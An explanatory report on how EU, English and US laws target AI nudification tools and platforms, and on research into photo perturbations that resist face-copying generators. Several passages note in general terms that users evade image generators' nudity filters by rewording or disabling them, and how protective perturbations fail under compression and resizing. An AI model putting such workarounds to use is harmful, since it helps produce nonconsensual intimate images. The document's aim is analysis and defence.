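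Seizing a domain redirects its address but does not necessarily delete the files behind it. An operator who still has the files can register a new address, and Ali says the office will keep watching for this. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no lasting fall in activity elsewhere after MrDeepFakes closed, which gives some reason to expect it. The seizures also targeted collections of mostly famous women that anyone could find online. If a colleague makes a fake from a woman's profile picture and shows it around at work, it will not be on a site like these, and in New York she would first have to establish that showing someone the image on a phone counts as dissemination.

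## Laws aimed at the tools and the platforms

Police can charge someone over a fake only if they find out who made or shared it. The companies that supply generators and host images are usually easier to identify, so lawmakers have given them duties too. Some laws try to stop tools from making fakes, while others require platforms to take a fake down once somebody reports it.

### What the EU has banned

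*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and both took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that make CSAM, regardless of consent.

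The AI Act separates providers, who put an AI system on the market, from deployers, who use one. A provider may not offer a system in either of these situations:

- Making the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly make the material without significant technical modification, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. A photographer who retouches portraits with an unfiltered editor does not break it, even if the company that sold the editor does. A user who produces the material by accident does not break it either.

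Recital 12, a paragraph of the preamble that helps courts interpret the articles, narrows the ban further. It lists the intimate parts, which include exposed buttocks and female breasts. A depiction counts as realistic if the person's face, voice or body is credible, even when the setting is absurd. Cartoons don't meet this test. The ban also excludes virtual fitting rooms, medical images and partial nudity that reveals none of the listed parts.

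The ban would therefore not apply to many of the pictures in the Grok scandal, because most bikinis cover everything on the list. It might apply to an edit that puts a woman in a thong. This limit makes sense if the aim is to exempt swimwear advertising, but a woman who finds that a stranger has edited her photograph to put her in a bikini will have to rely on other laws.

The ban also doesn't apply to edits of an existing intimate picture that expose nothing more and don't change the sexual activity shown. This exclusion may create a gap for face-swapping. If a user puts a colleague's face on a picture of a nude stranger, the app's developer could argue that the edit exposed nothing more because the body was already nude. A regulator could answer that the app had generated a new image of the colleague, who had not been exposed before, and that the recital's examples are harmless changes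 such as a new background or better contrast. The regulator's reading fits the purpose of the ban better, but the wording is open to dispute. The question affects many developers, since most of the face-swapping apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested accepted a nude body.

### How good a filter must be

A general image editor is not intended for making fake nudes, so its provider's legal position depends on its safeguards. The article requires measures that "reliably prevent" the prohibited material. Recital 12 is more lenient, treating measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

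Neither passage gives an acceptable failure rate, and a filter's failure rate on a single request can be misleading because users can try again. If a filter fails with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that it fails at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With a failure rate of 2%, someone who tries five times has about a 10% chance of getting a fake, rising to 64% after 50 tries. These figures assume independent attempts and probably understate the risk, since people learn from refusals how to reword a request. A provider can lower the failure rate $p$ with better filters, and can also lower the number of attempts $n$ by suspending an account after a few refused requests. The recital lists possible measures of both kinds: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse.

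Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude pictures of a person, but that users can get around the blocks. A successful workaround doesn't automatically make an image editor illegal, but providers must plan for foreseeable misuse, including workarounds that need no significant technical change, and correct misuse that they observe or that others report. A company that learns that a certain wording defeats its filter is probably safe if it fixes the fault within days, but probably not if it leaves it for months.

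Filters also have to work for everyone. If a filter fails only for people with dark skin, as some did in the face-swapping test, it would be hard to argue that it "reliably" prevents fakes, even if its average failure rate was low.

Because adequacy is tied to the state of the art, the standard rises as filters improve. That is good for potential victims, but a small developer can't always copy what Google does. The recital allows for this by requiring measures to be reasonable for the particular system. Official guidance could clarify how much allowance a small developer gets. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day it took effect, according to its announcement *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply for at least five weeks without final guidance. Even the final version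 won't bind the courts.

### Undressing sites with a consent checkbox

A site that advertises undressing is an easy case for the law, because the prohibited images are its purpose. Yet Mantzarlis and Shultz found that nine of the ten most popular sites were still reachable from at least two EU countries on the first day of the ban (*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026).

The researchers also tested the sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, eight of the ten sites removed clothing, and six undressed her fully without payment. The only safeguard the researchers found was a box that users ticked to confirm they had the necessary consent.

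A consent checkbox probably would not make such a site legal. Bot Mutiny quotes a Commission memo under which undressing apps are banned unless they have adequate technical safeguards. Under Recital 12, a system intended for intimate images should come with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. The uploader ticks the box, and he may never have met the woman in the photograph. A site that verified the identity of the person in the picture and asked her directly would have a much better case, but few people who want fake nude images of a classmate would use it.

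The audit is weak evidence of whether the ban will work, because no authority could have closed the sites on the ban's first day. Still, the operators had known the rules since the EU published them on 24 July, and most of the ten had evidently stayed in the market. Repeating the test six months later would be more informative, especially if the researchers also checked whether smaller sites had taken over the traffic.

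### Models that anyone can download

Openly released weights, the files that contain a trained model, are the hardest of the common cases. The AI Act exempts much open-source software from its other rules, but not from its prohibitions. However, the ban applies to AI "systems", and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of a system when somebody adds more, such as an interface. A website that runs a downloaded model is clearly a system, but a file of weights on its own might not be. The same doubt applies to a likeness model, which does nothing until its user loads it into a generator.

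If a release counts as a system, the next question is what qualifies as a "significant technical modification". Users of the first Stable Diffusion could easily disable its filter, which a provider could hardly call significant. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of nude pictures probably would be significant. The common practice of downloading and loading somebody else's add-on file falls between the two, because making the file took skill but using it takes only a few clicks.

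Koever reports that the new rules treat a deliberately altered open model, such as one with its original safeguards removed, as a new development and hold the person who altered it liable. This addresses a concern raised by AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, which had warned that making developers liable for every conceivable misuse would stifle open research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

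The drawback is that the person who removes the safeguards may be anonymous, or may have uploaded the result as a hobby. The AI Act's rules on placing a product on the market cover commercial activity, which can include supplying the product for free. An amateur who earns nothing may fall outside these rules, and so might many of the people who uploaded likeness models to Civitai.

A developer also can't repair a model that is already on other people's computers. Recital 12 allows for this by requiring that corrective measures be reasonable given how the developer released the system. The best time to act is therefore before release. Removing sexual pictures from the training data still has some effect after the model is downloaded, as the fall in sexual variants of Stable Diffusion 2 suggests, but users can delete a separate filter.

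### What the ban leaves to criminal law

A teenager who uses a phone app to make a fake nude of a classmate almost certainly doesn't break the AI Act. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for a personal, non-professional activity, even if it is malicious. The rule against using an AI system to make such material therefore applies mainly to businesses, organisations and people who make fakes for money.

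This leaves only national criminal law to cover people who make such images for private use, and EU countries are not required to criminalize what they do. If a country did only the minimum required by the EU directive on violence against women, a man there could make a fake nude of an adult colleague and look at it at home without breaking either EU-derived rule, although the company that sold him the tool could face a fine of millions of euros.

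The exemption is defensible because the AI Act is mostly a product safety law, and the officials who enforce it are used to inspecting companies. Searching a bedroom or questioning a 15-year-old is better left to police, who work under rules designed to protect suspects. But the exemption means that a victim's protection against private fakes depends on the country she lives in and on whether suppliers obey the Act.

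Professional users can fall under both kinds of law. Under the European Union's regulation, the ban doesn't prevent a prosecution for the same conduct, but countries must respect the principle that nobody is punished twice for one offence.

### Fines and authorities

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the higher of the two limits applies to most companies, while small and medium-sized ones get the lower. If $T$ is turnover in millions of euros, the limits are

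$$F_{\text{large}} = \max(35,\ 0.07\,T) \qquad F_{\text{small}} = \min(35,\ 0.07\,T)$$

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. An undressing site with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which is 0.4% of the headline figure. Even if a single small company had earned the $36 million a year that Mantzarlis estimated for the whole undressing business, its fine could not have exceeded about $2.5 million.

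For small operators, a fine may matter less than losing their website, payment service or advertising. EU product safety law lets national authorities order a website blocked when they have no other effective way to remove a serious risk. That power is useful against operators outside the EU who ignore their letters, though such operators can still open another site under a new name.

National authorities enforce most of the ban. The German authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks. Koever cites a report that it has received more than 40 new posts for its tasks. Austria had not named an authority by the day the ban began, as the country's green party, Grüne (2026), complained in a press release. Without an authority to receive complaints, victims can make little use of their right to complain.

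The Commission's AI Office supervises an AI system when the same company, or group of companies, built both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The Commission also has powers over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It therefore oversees Grok, while a national authority usually oversees a small site that runs somebody else's open model. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system that the office alone supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

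The European Commission has opened an online complaint tool for systems within the AI Office's remit. People can also sue providers, which could help victims in countries with slow regulators. But they would have to find the provider first, and a court in Vienna may have little power over a company whose address is a mailbox on another continent.

### England's offence of supplying a generator

In England and Wales, it has also been an offence since 29 June 2026, under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

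A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. This wording avoids the EU's difficulty over whether a file of weights is a system. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was supplied for that use, so prosecutors don't have to prove what the supplier privately intended. A site's name, its advertisements and the example pictures on its opening page would be relevant.

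The offence doesn't require anyone to have made a fake, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove a lack of consent. A company that sells a generator for consenting adults therefore has to prove, as its defence, that it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool without the depicted person's consent. Other defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence services, and work on the online safety duties of Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. There is no special defence for academic researchers, so a university team that adapts a generator to test filters may face legal risk if it shares the tool.

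Directors and managers also commit the offence if they consent to it or knowingly ignore it. For a small operator, this may be a bigger threat than the EU's fine. He could close a company that owed €140,000 and start another, but that wouldn't keep him out of prison. An offender sentenced to at least 12 months must also follow the rules for registered sex offenders.

Internet providers that only carry data are exempt. A company that stores a user's file is also exempt if it didn't know that the file was, or contained, such a generator and removed it promptly after finding out. How much a host must know will matter to sites such as Hugging Face. A host probably couldn't identify which files to remove from a report that a large share of image editors lack filters, but it probably could if a complaint named one demo and showed what it produces.

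The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* gave police guidance on the offence and its exemptions in October 2026, three and a half months after the offence came into force. The guidance is non-statutory, so it doesn't change what prosecutors must prove. It is mainly for chief officers but may also help organisations that support victims. Officers who have never handled such a case need guidance like this because they can't judge "reasonable steps" without knowing which steps were technically available.

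The offence covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies. It is less clear how far it applies to a foreigner who runs a site from another country, and arresting them would require that country's help in any case.

The table compares how the EU and English rules would probably apply to common products. Courts have yet to settle the uncertain answers.

| Product | EU ban | English supply offence |
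|---|---|---|
| Undressing site with a consent checkbox | Banned | Offence |
| General editor with strong, maintained filters | Allowed | Probably no offence |
| Face-swapping app with no nudity filter | Probably banned, subject to the dispute over existing nude pictures | Depends on what a reasonable person would think it was for |
| General model released as weights only | Uncertain | Probably no offence |
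| Model adapted for undressing, released as weights only | Uncertain | Offence, unless a defence applies |
| Edit that leaves a woman in ordinary underwear | Outside the ban unless it exposes a listed part | Counts as an intimate image |

### Minnesota's law and other action over Grok

Minnesota passed the first US state ban on undressing technology in websites and apps. The governor signed it in May 2026 after legislators voted 197 to 1 for it. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI sued the state in federal court days before the law was due to take effect on 1 August.

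xAI argued that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers far too much. According to TechSpot, the company said it might reach harmless pictures of people in swimwear or of men without shirts. It also calculated that a business whose users generated 100,000 prohibited images would owe $50 billion, which works out at $500,000 per image. A court could presumably award less, but even a hundredth of that sum would be a strong reason to block doubtful requests, including some lawful ones.

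The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that legislatures have some power over the tools that let such images spread. The dispute resembles the one over private creation, except that the speaker is harder to identify. If a user types the request and the company's model generates the picture, both the user and the company could claim the picture as their speech, and each could blame the other for the harm.

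The court has twice refused to suspend the law. xAI first asked for an emergency order before 1 August, as the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) records, and Judge Donovan Frank denied it on 31 July. On 4 September he denied a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement for the rest of the lawsuit. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his finding that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". He also counted the company's delay against it. xAI sued almost three months after the law was enacted, which suggested to him that it didn't really fear irreparable harm.

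But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. Minnesota could still lose the case. His reasoning about delay also would not help the state against a company that sued promptly, so the September ruling is a weak precedent for other states that want to copy the law.

The law has already had a practical effect. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that Grok had changed in the state before the September ruling. A large company with a known address and a lot to lose may adapt to a ban even while fighting it in court, but the anonymous operators in the EU audit had much less reason to adapt.

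Governments elsewhere acted faster in January 2026, though mostly with older powers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and restored access within weeks, after X promised better safeguards. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January under Britain's Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA). X had introduced both of its main restrictions by 14 January, before either regulator could have reached a finding. The threat of action probably contributed, but X was also facing a wave of bad publicity, so it's impossible to say how much of the change the regulators caused.

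### Removal within 48 hours

Once a fake intimate image of a woman is online, laws on tools do not help her, but in the United States the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives her a quicker remedy than prosecution. Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have had to let people report intimate images, real or fake, that were published without their consent, and to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Covered platforms are, broadly, public services for user-generated content and services that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images.

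A valid request has to identify the image, include enough information for the platform to find it, state in good faith that the person did not consent, and provide a signature and contact details. The victim doesn't need a lawyer or a court order, and doesn't need to know who posted the image.

The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. This requirement is better suited to a time when intimate images were scarce, because single-image personalization now lets a harasser turn one selfie into 20 different fakes in a few minutes, and none is an identical copy of another. Unless the platform does more than the law requires, the victim has to find and report all 20.

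The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or provide no way to submit them. The week before, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X. Platforms can face a civil penalty of about $53,000 per violation.

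The agency has also sent letters to 12 undressing sites. The removal duty is poorly suited to these sites. A victim can ask a site to remove her picture from a public gallery of customers' fakes, but if the site gives each picture only to the customer who ordered it, she will probably never know that hers exists, and there may be no public post to remove. Letters may still persuade an operator to shut down or stop serving Americans, but an operator whom nobody can locate can ignore them with little risk.

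### The fear of wrongful removal

Digital rights groups worry that people will use the removal duty to get lawful pictures taken down. The act protects a platform that removes a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be legal. It doesn't require an appeal for the person who posted the picture, and it has no special penalty for a false request.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 removal requests, of which 950 are genuine and 50 target lawful pictures. If it removes everything, it wrongly takes down 50 lawful pictures but risks no penalty. If it reviews each request and wrongly rejects 2% of the genuine ones, it leaves 19 illegal images online and faces a maximum penalty of about $1 million. The real risk is lower because the act punishes a failure to comply "reasonably", which should excuse some honest errors, but removing everything is still cheaper and safer for the platform.

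The people most exposed to false requests are probably adult performers, whose work is easy to mistake for NCII, and people who publish sexual education or art. Politicians might also file false requests. In March 2025, before he signed the act, President Trump told Congress that he would use the act for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

A rule limited to intimate images is less likely to suppress valuable speech than a general right against imitations, such as the one in the NO FAKES Act, because few news reports or political jokes need a realistic nude picture of a real person. Delay also hurts the victim more than in most disputes over content, since her classmates or colleagues may all see the image within a day. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline and still require platforms to tell users why they removed a picture, offer a quick review and restore lawful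 material.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the United States and the United Kingdom, which both now require removal within 48 hours, with the EU, which sets no deadline in hours. The DSA requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content, but its strictest duties apply only to the largest services, and most of the fakes are on small sites, often outside the EU.

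Researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. Their headline finding is that about one in six women members appear in sexual deepfakes or are "associated" with them. They found fakes still online of eight members, all women, or about 3% of the women in the parliament. The one-in-six figure also includes search results for pages that no longer work or may never have held a fake.

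A weaker form of association is the "gateway" page, which puts a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to an undressing tool. The researchers found such pages for 22 members. A gateway page supplies the one photograph that a user needs, but it may contain neither a fake to remove nor an AI system to ban, so it can fall outside both kinds of law. Shultz and colleagues want the EU ban to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open models.

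For 26 members, search engines still listed results from domains that had been taken down, for example after a seizure. The researchers counted 50 affected members in total, with some belonging to more than one group. They recommend that search engines automatically drop every result for a seized domain. This would cost little and would stop a closed site's old pages from connecting a woman's name with pornography.

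### Pressure on app stores, search engines and hosts

Many users find undressing tools through large companies that could stop listing them. On the first day of its ban, the European Commission sent requests for information under the DSA to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to keep people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

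A request for information is an early step and doesn't mean a company has broken the law. But the answers could be useful, because Apple and Google know how many people installed each app, how much it earned and how long it stayed on sale after the first complaint, while outside investigators can only count the apps they find. The companies also can't easily claim they were unaware of the problem, since AI Forensics and WIRED had already exposed dozens of disguised apps in their stores.

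In the United States, San Francisco's city attorney has written to Apple and Google, after first taking action against the sites themselves. In August 2024 his office sued the operators of 16 undressing websites under state consumer law, and by June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. One company, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent injunction. Most enforcement against undressing sites has achieved less, although these results don't show whether users found another site. Removing an app from a store can cut off many more users at once than suing one operator can.

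After a store removes an app, the developer can submit it again in disguise. A reviewer who checks an app only before approval can't detect web content that the developer changes later. To catch these apps, stores would have to repeat the tests after approval and open apps through their advertisements as well as in the usual way.

Hugging Face has faced similar pressure from the US Congress, whose Joint Economic Committee wrote to the company about Bouchaud and Semenzin's audit. The site differs from an app store in that most of its material has legitimate uses and much of it comes from volunteers. It could still treat browser demos more strictly than files of weights, which are meant for specialists. A person with one photograph and no technical skill can use a demo, and Hugging Face can switch it off without deleting the model behind it.

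Payment companies may have more influence over the dedicated sites than app stores or hosts do. Grüne named Visa, Mastercard and Google as companies that should answer for their part in the trade. Shultz and colleagues propose that app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars have a legal duty of care and be liable for failing to prevent abuse. But most undressing sites also take cryptocurrency, so a card ban would probably deter only their less determined customers.

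## Experiments with protective changes to photographs

Laws and removal requests usually take effect after someone has built a tool or made a fake. Researchers have also looked for ways people can protect a photograph before posting it. One is a protective perturbation, a barely visible change meant to stop models from copying the person in the photograph.

### How a small change misleads a model

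An encoder method copies a person through her face embedding, so a defender can try to alter the photograph in a way that moves the embedding far from the original. Let $x$ be the photograph, $d$ the change and $f$ the face encoder. The defender looks for

$$\min_{d}\ \cos\big(f(x),\,f(x+d)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i |d_i|\le e$$

The condition on the right means that no colour value may change by more than the budget $e$. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 128 can change to anything from 120 to 136. Changes of this size are hard to see on hair or a patterned shirt, but they can look like faint grain on smooth skin or a clear sky.

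Small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose changing one value by one step lowers the similarity by a millionth, and these effects add up. Changing every value by eight steps in the right direction would then lower the similarity by 1.2, more than enough to take it from 1 to 0. Random grain of the same strength would do little, because its effects mostly cancel out.

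Real encoders are more complicated than this, so the program works in small steps. It calculates which way to move each value, moves all of them slightly, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats, often about 200 times.

Researchers usually report visibility as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{r}$$

Here $r$ is the typical (root-mean-square) change in a colour value, so a higher ratio means a less visible perturbation. The typical change is about 6.4 steps at 32 decibels and about 2.6 at 40 decibels.

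### Defences against fine-tuning

The first protective tools were meant to defeat face recognition. According to *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), Fawkes and LowKey introduced the idea of altering one's own photographs before posting them. Anti-DreamBooth (2023) applied the idea to image generators. It alters a person's photographs so that a model fine-tuned on them learns a distorted version of that person, and it simulates the fine-tuning while choosing the changes.

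Researchers are still improving these defences. *Location Matters* (2026) describes one tested against DreamBooth and against generators and fine-tuning methods it was not designed for. In the main test, 89% of the images from a model fine-tuned on protected photographs contained no detectable face, and the average similarity to the real person was only 0.09.

Encoder methods don't train on the victim's photograph, so protective changes to it can't disrupt training. When Song and colleagues tried Anti-DreamBooth against InstantID, it lowered average similarity only from 0.775 to 0.753.

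### IDProtector

Song and colleagues designed IDProtector for encoders instead. They trained a network on 190,000 celebrity photographs for ten days, using four data-centre GPUs. The trained network produces the perturbation for a new photograph in a single pass of 0.173 seconds, while the earlier methods they timed took between 23 and 323 seconds. The perturbation budget is 9/255.

IDProtector targets two families of encoders, CLIP and the face-recognition network ArcFace, because most single-photograph methods use at least one of them. During training, the developers penalised visible noise and shifted the position of the face slightly at random, so that the perturbation would not depend on exact alignment. They then tested it on 50 photographs from the same celebrity collection that the network had not seen:

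| Generator | Similarity without protection | With Anti-DreamBooth | With IDProtector |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstantID | 0.775 | 0.753 | 0.231 |
| PhotoMaker | 0.265 | 0.255 | 0.123 |
| IP-Adapter-Plus | 0.240 | 0.222 | 0.114 |
| IP-Adapter | 0.176 | 0.155 | 0.060 |

The InstantID result matters most, because the other three generators copied these faces poorly even from unprotected photographs. Results on 50 photographs from a second collection were similar.

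IDProtector also worked on generators not used to train it. The generated images' similarity to the person fell from 0.672 to 0.131 on Jing Gou, a commercial service, and from 0.199 to 0.098 on Midjourney, although Midjourney's images hardly resembled the person even without protection.

The faster method protects less well than a version that worked out the changes for each photograph separately. That version brought InstantID's similarity down to −0.166, but it took more than an hour per photograph. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that the noise is not fully invisible.

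### IDGuardian

*No Way To Steal My Face* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents IDGuardian, which is meant to work against both encoders and fine-tuning. It makes the protected photograph less similar to the original in two encoders, FaceNet and CLIP. At each step, a generator also predicts the noise twice, once with the original photograph as its reference and once with the protected one. IDGuardian chooses changes that push these predictions apart, which makes the generated face drift away from the person's real one.

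Xiong and colleagues tested three limits on how much each pixel could change. The protection was too weak at 4/255, and 16/255 visibly damaged the photograph, so they chose 8/255. Protecting one photograph took 47 seconds, and the resulting image quality measured 32.19 decibels, almost the same as IDProtector's 32.10 in their test.

The experiments used photographs of 50 people and seven generation methods. The scores are averages from three face encoders, so they cannot be compared with those in the previous table.

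| Method | Without protection | Anti-DreamBooth | IDProtector | IDGuardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 0.382 | 0.307 | 0.291 | 0.036 |
| IP-Adapter, larger face version | 0.582 | 0.548 | 0.425 | 0.126 |
| BLIP-Diffusion | 0.336 | 0.271 | 0.263 | 0.220 |
| Infinite-ID | 0.675 | 0.620 | 0.603 | 0.444 |
| PhotoMaker | 0.327 | 0.272 | 0.240 | 0.142 |
| DreamBooth | 0.525 | 0.433 | 0.402 | 0.336 |
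| InfiniteYou | 0.673 | 0.594 | 0.541 | 0.301 |

IDGuardian did best against the two versions of IP-Adapter, which is unsurprising because it used the larger one to calculate its changes to the photographs. Results against the other five methods better indicate how it would perform against an abuser's unknown tool. Infinite-ID still scored 0.444 with protected photographs, higher than three of the seven methods scored with unprotected ones.

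FaceNet, one of the three encoders used for scoring, was also one of the encoders IDGuardian was trained to mislead. This overlap could have inflated the results, but apparently not by much. Averaged over all seven methods, the FaceNet score fell by 58%, while the score from ArcFace, which IDGuardian had not used, fell by 54%.

IDProtector looks weaker in this test than in its developers' own. Against PhotoMaker, it cut similarity by about a quarter in this test, compared with about half in the developers' test. The two tests used different photographs and scores, and PhotoMaker also did better in its own developers' test than in this one.

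Xiong and colleagues also asked people which generated faces looked least like the originals, and 92% of the responses chose faces generated from photos protected by IDGuardian. This shows that IDGuardian beat the other defences, but not that a friend would fail to recognise the person. They published example pictures but no scores for four commercial services.

Whether any of these results counts as protection also depends on the cut-off. IDGuardian defeated Infinite-ID if a score must reach 0.5 to count as the same person, but failed if 0.4 is enough. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* raises this problem in research on evading face recognition, and adds that the picture tested may not be the version that a real system would process.

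### Protecting photographs from image editors

A perturbation against an image editor serves a different purpose because the editor processes the whole photograph, not just an embedding of the face. Most such methods are designed to ruin every edit, but TarPro (Shen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to block only harmful ones.

Let $g$ be the editor, $h$ a harmful request, and $b$ the same request without its harmful part. TarPro looks for changes within the budget that make this sum as small as possible:

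$$M\big[g(x+d,h),\,g(x,b)\big]\;+\;0.1\,M\big[g(x+d,b),\,g(x,b)\big]$$

$M$ measures the difference between two pictures. The first term makes the editor leave out the harmful part of a request, so asking for a beach background and a nude body produces only the beach. The second term keeps ordinary edits working.

Shen and colleagues tested the defence on synthetic portraits with three image editors released between 2023 and 2025, limiting the change to each pixel value to 8/255 of its full range. They used an automatic checker to count outputs that contained nudity, gore or violence. For comparison, they included PhotoGuard, an earlier defence that tries to spoil all edits.

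| Editor | Harmful outputs without protection | With PhotoGuard | With TarPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 49.3% | 33.6% | 9.9% |
| MagicBrush | 51.4% | 48.0% | 9.5% |
| HQ-Edit | 47.4% | 85.3% | 11.1% |

PhotoGuard's 85.3% is odd. The checker may have misclassified distorted pictures as harmful. If so, the other percentages could contain similar errors. TarPro's changes, at more than 40 decibels, were also much less visible than those of the face defences.

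If a protection fails 10% of the time, ten independent attempts would give someone about a 65% chance of at least one harmful output. But some photographs may resist every request and others none, and the published averages don't show whether this happens.

TarPro is designed to block only sexual or violent edits, which makes it more practical because people can still edit their own pictures in other ways. But it also lets through any other kind of fake. Putting a stranger in an advertisement or a compromising place, for example, involves the kind of background change that TarPro is designed to allow.

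The editors in that test are also much weaker than the ones people now use. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested PhotoGuard and several later defences on the commercial editors GPT-Image, Gemini and Grok, and found them ineffective. Their own method, also called MIRAGE, makes the photograph look like prohibited material to the service's filter, so the service refuses any request to edit it instead of producing a spoiled edit. With a budget of 16/255, this worked more than 88% of the time on all three services. Halving the budget cut the rate on Grok to 75%.

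MIRAGE depends on the service having a filter. It doesn't work against an undressing website that allows such material, or against an open model on the abuser's own computer. Companies can also change their filters without telling anyone, which is why Nasery and colleagues reran all their experiments on 10 June 2026. The changes could also trigger a social network's filter when the owner posts her harmless photograph. At 16/255, they leave visible marks.

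### Compression, resizing and cleaning

A photograph rarely reaches an abuser exactly as its owner saved it. Social networks compress pictures, phones resize them, and people share screenshots. These changes alter the fine detail that contains most protective perturbations, even though they aren't intended to remove them.

The developers' own tests of single changes to protected photographs are fairly encouraging. After compression, InstantID's similarity on photographs protected by IDProtector rose only from 0.231 to 0.241. IDGuardian's results varied more. Compression raised similarity from 0.301 to 0.322 with InfiniteYou, but from 0.126 to 0.340 with the larger version of IP-Adapter, which removed nearly half of the protection. Stronger compression raised the latter to about 0.40. A published method for cleaning protected images had about the same effect as mild compression. Xiong and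 colleagues call IDGuardian robust, which is fair for most of the seven methods but overstated for the larger IP-Adapter.

Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, object that photographs usually go through several such changes in a row. They tested eight other defences on 100 portraits. For all eight, compressing and then resizing the photographs made the fakes from protected photographs more similar to the fakes from unprotected ones.

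The size of the loss varied greatly. DF-RAP, a defence designed to withstand compression on social networks, lost most of its effect. Its score rose from 0.51 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means that protection makes no difference to the fake. FaceLock's score rose only from 0.52 to 0.60. A perturbation designed to withstand one kind of change evidently may not withstand several combined.

Resizing is a particular problem for pictures from modern phones. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, note that people share photographs of 10 megapixels or more, which editors first shrink to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels. A perturbation of evenly spread fine grain keeps only $1/s^2$ of its energy when the width and height shrink by a factor of $s$, or a sixteenth when $s = 4$. Many earlier tests avoided the problem by starting with small pictures.

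The SRIM method repeatedly finds the size at which a photograph is least protected and strengthens the perturbation there. Its developers tested it on 160 full-size photographs, measuring how much protection changed an edit on a scale where 0 means no change. At the least favourable size, SRIM scored 0.463 on one version of the FLUX.2 editor, compared with 0.192 for the best earlier method. SRIM also did better than the earlier methods with a quarter of their budget.

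Compression remained a weakness of SRIM, lowering its score from 0.398 to 0.150 in a smaller test. A harsher treatment lowered the score to 0.077. Protecting one photograph took almost three minutes on a data-centre GPU.

The score also has limits. The test edits added snow or turned the photograph into a watercolour, and only half of the photographs were of people. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025) points out that comparing edits made with and without protection shows that protection changed the edit, but not that the editor failed to do what the user asked. If the editor produces a different nude of the same woman from a protected photograph, the score counts the protection as a success even though she is no better off.

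The TarPro paper avoided that problem by counting harmful outputs directly, and found that the protection still blocked most of them after compression, cropping and two cleaning methods. MIRAGE also survived most ordinary processing, with a worst result of 72%. When Nasery and colleagues simulated a determined opponent who used other AI models to undo the protection, the refusal rate on Gemini and Grok fell to 12.5%, though the fakes looked less like the person.

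### Fifty photographs, five of them unprotected

Even a perfect perturbation would have a more basic problem. Suppose a woman has 50 photographs online. Each has a 90% chance of being protected, independently of the others, and the protection never fails. An abuser who needs $m$ clean photographs can find them with probability

$$P = \sum_{j=m}^{50} \binom{50}{j}\, 0.1^{\,j}\; 0.9^{\,50-j}$$

On average, five of the 50 are clean. If he needs 20 clean photographs for fine-tuning, his chance of finding them is about 1 in 42 million. If he needs only one, he fails only when all 50 are protected, so his chance of success is

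$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

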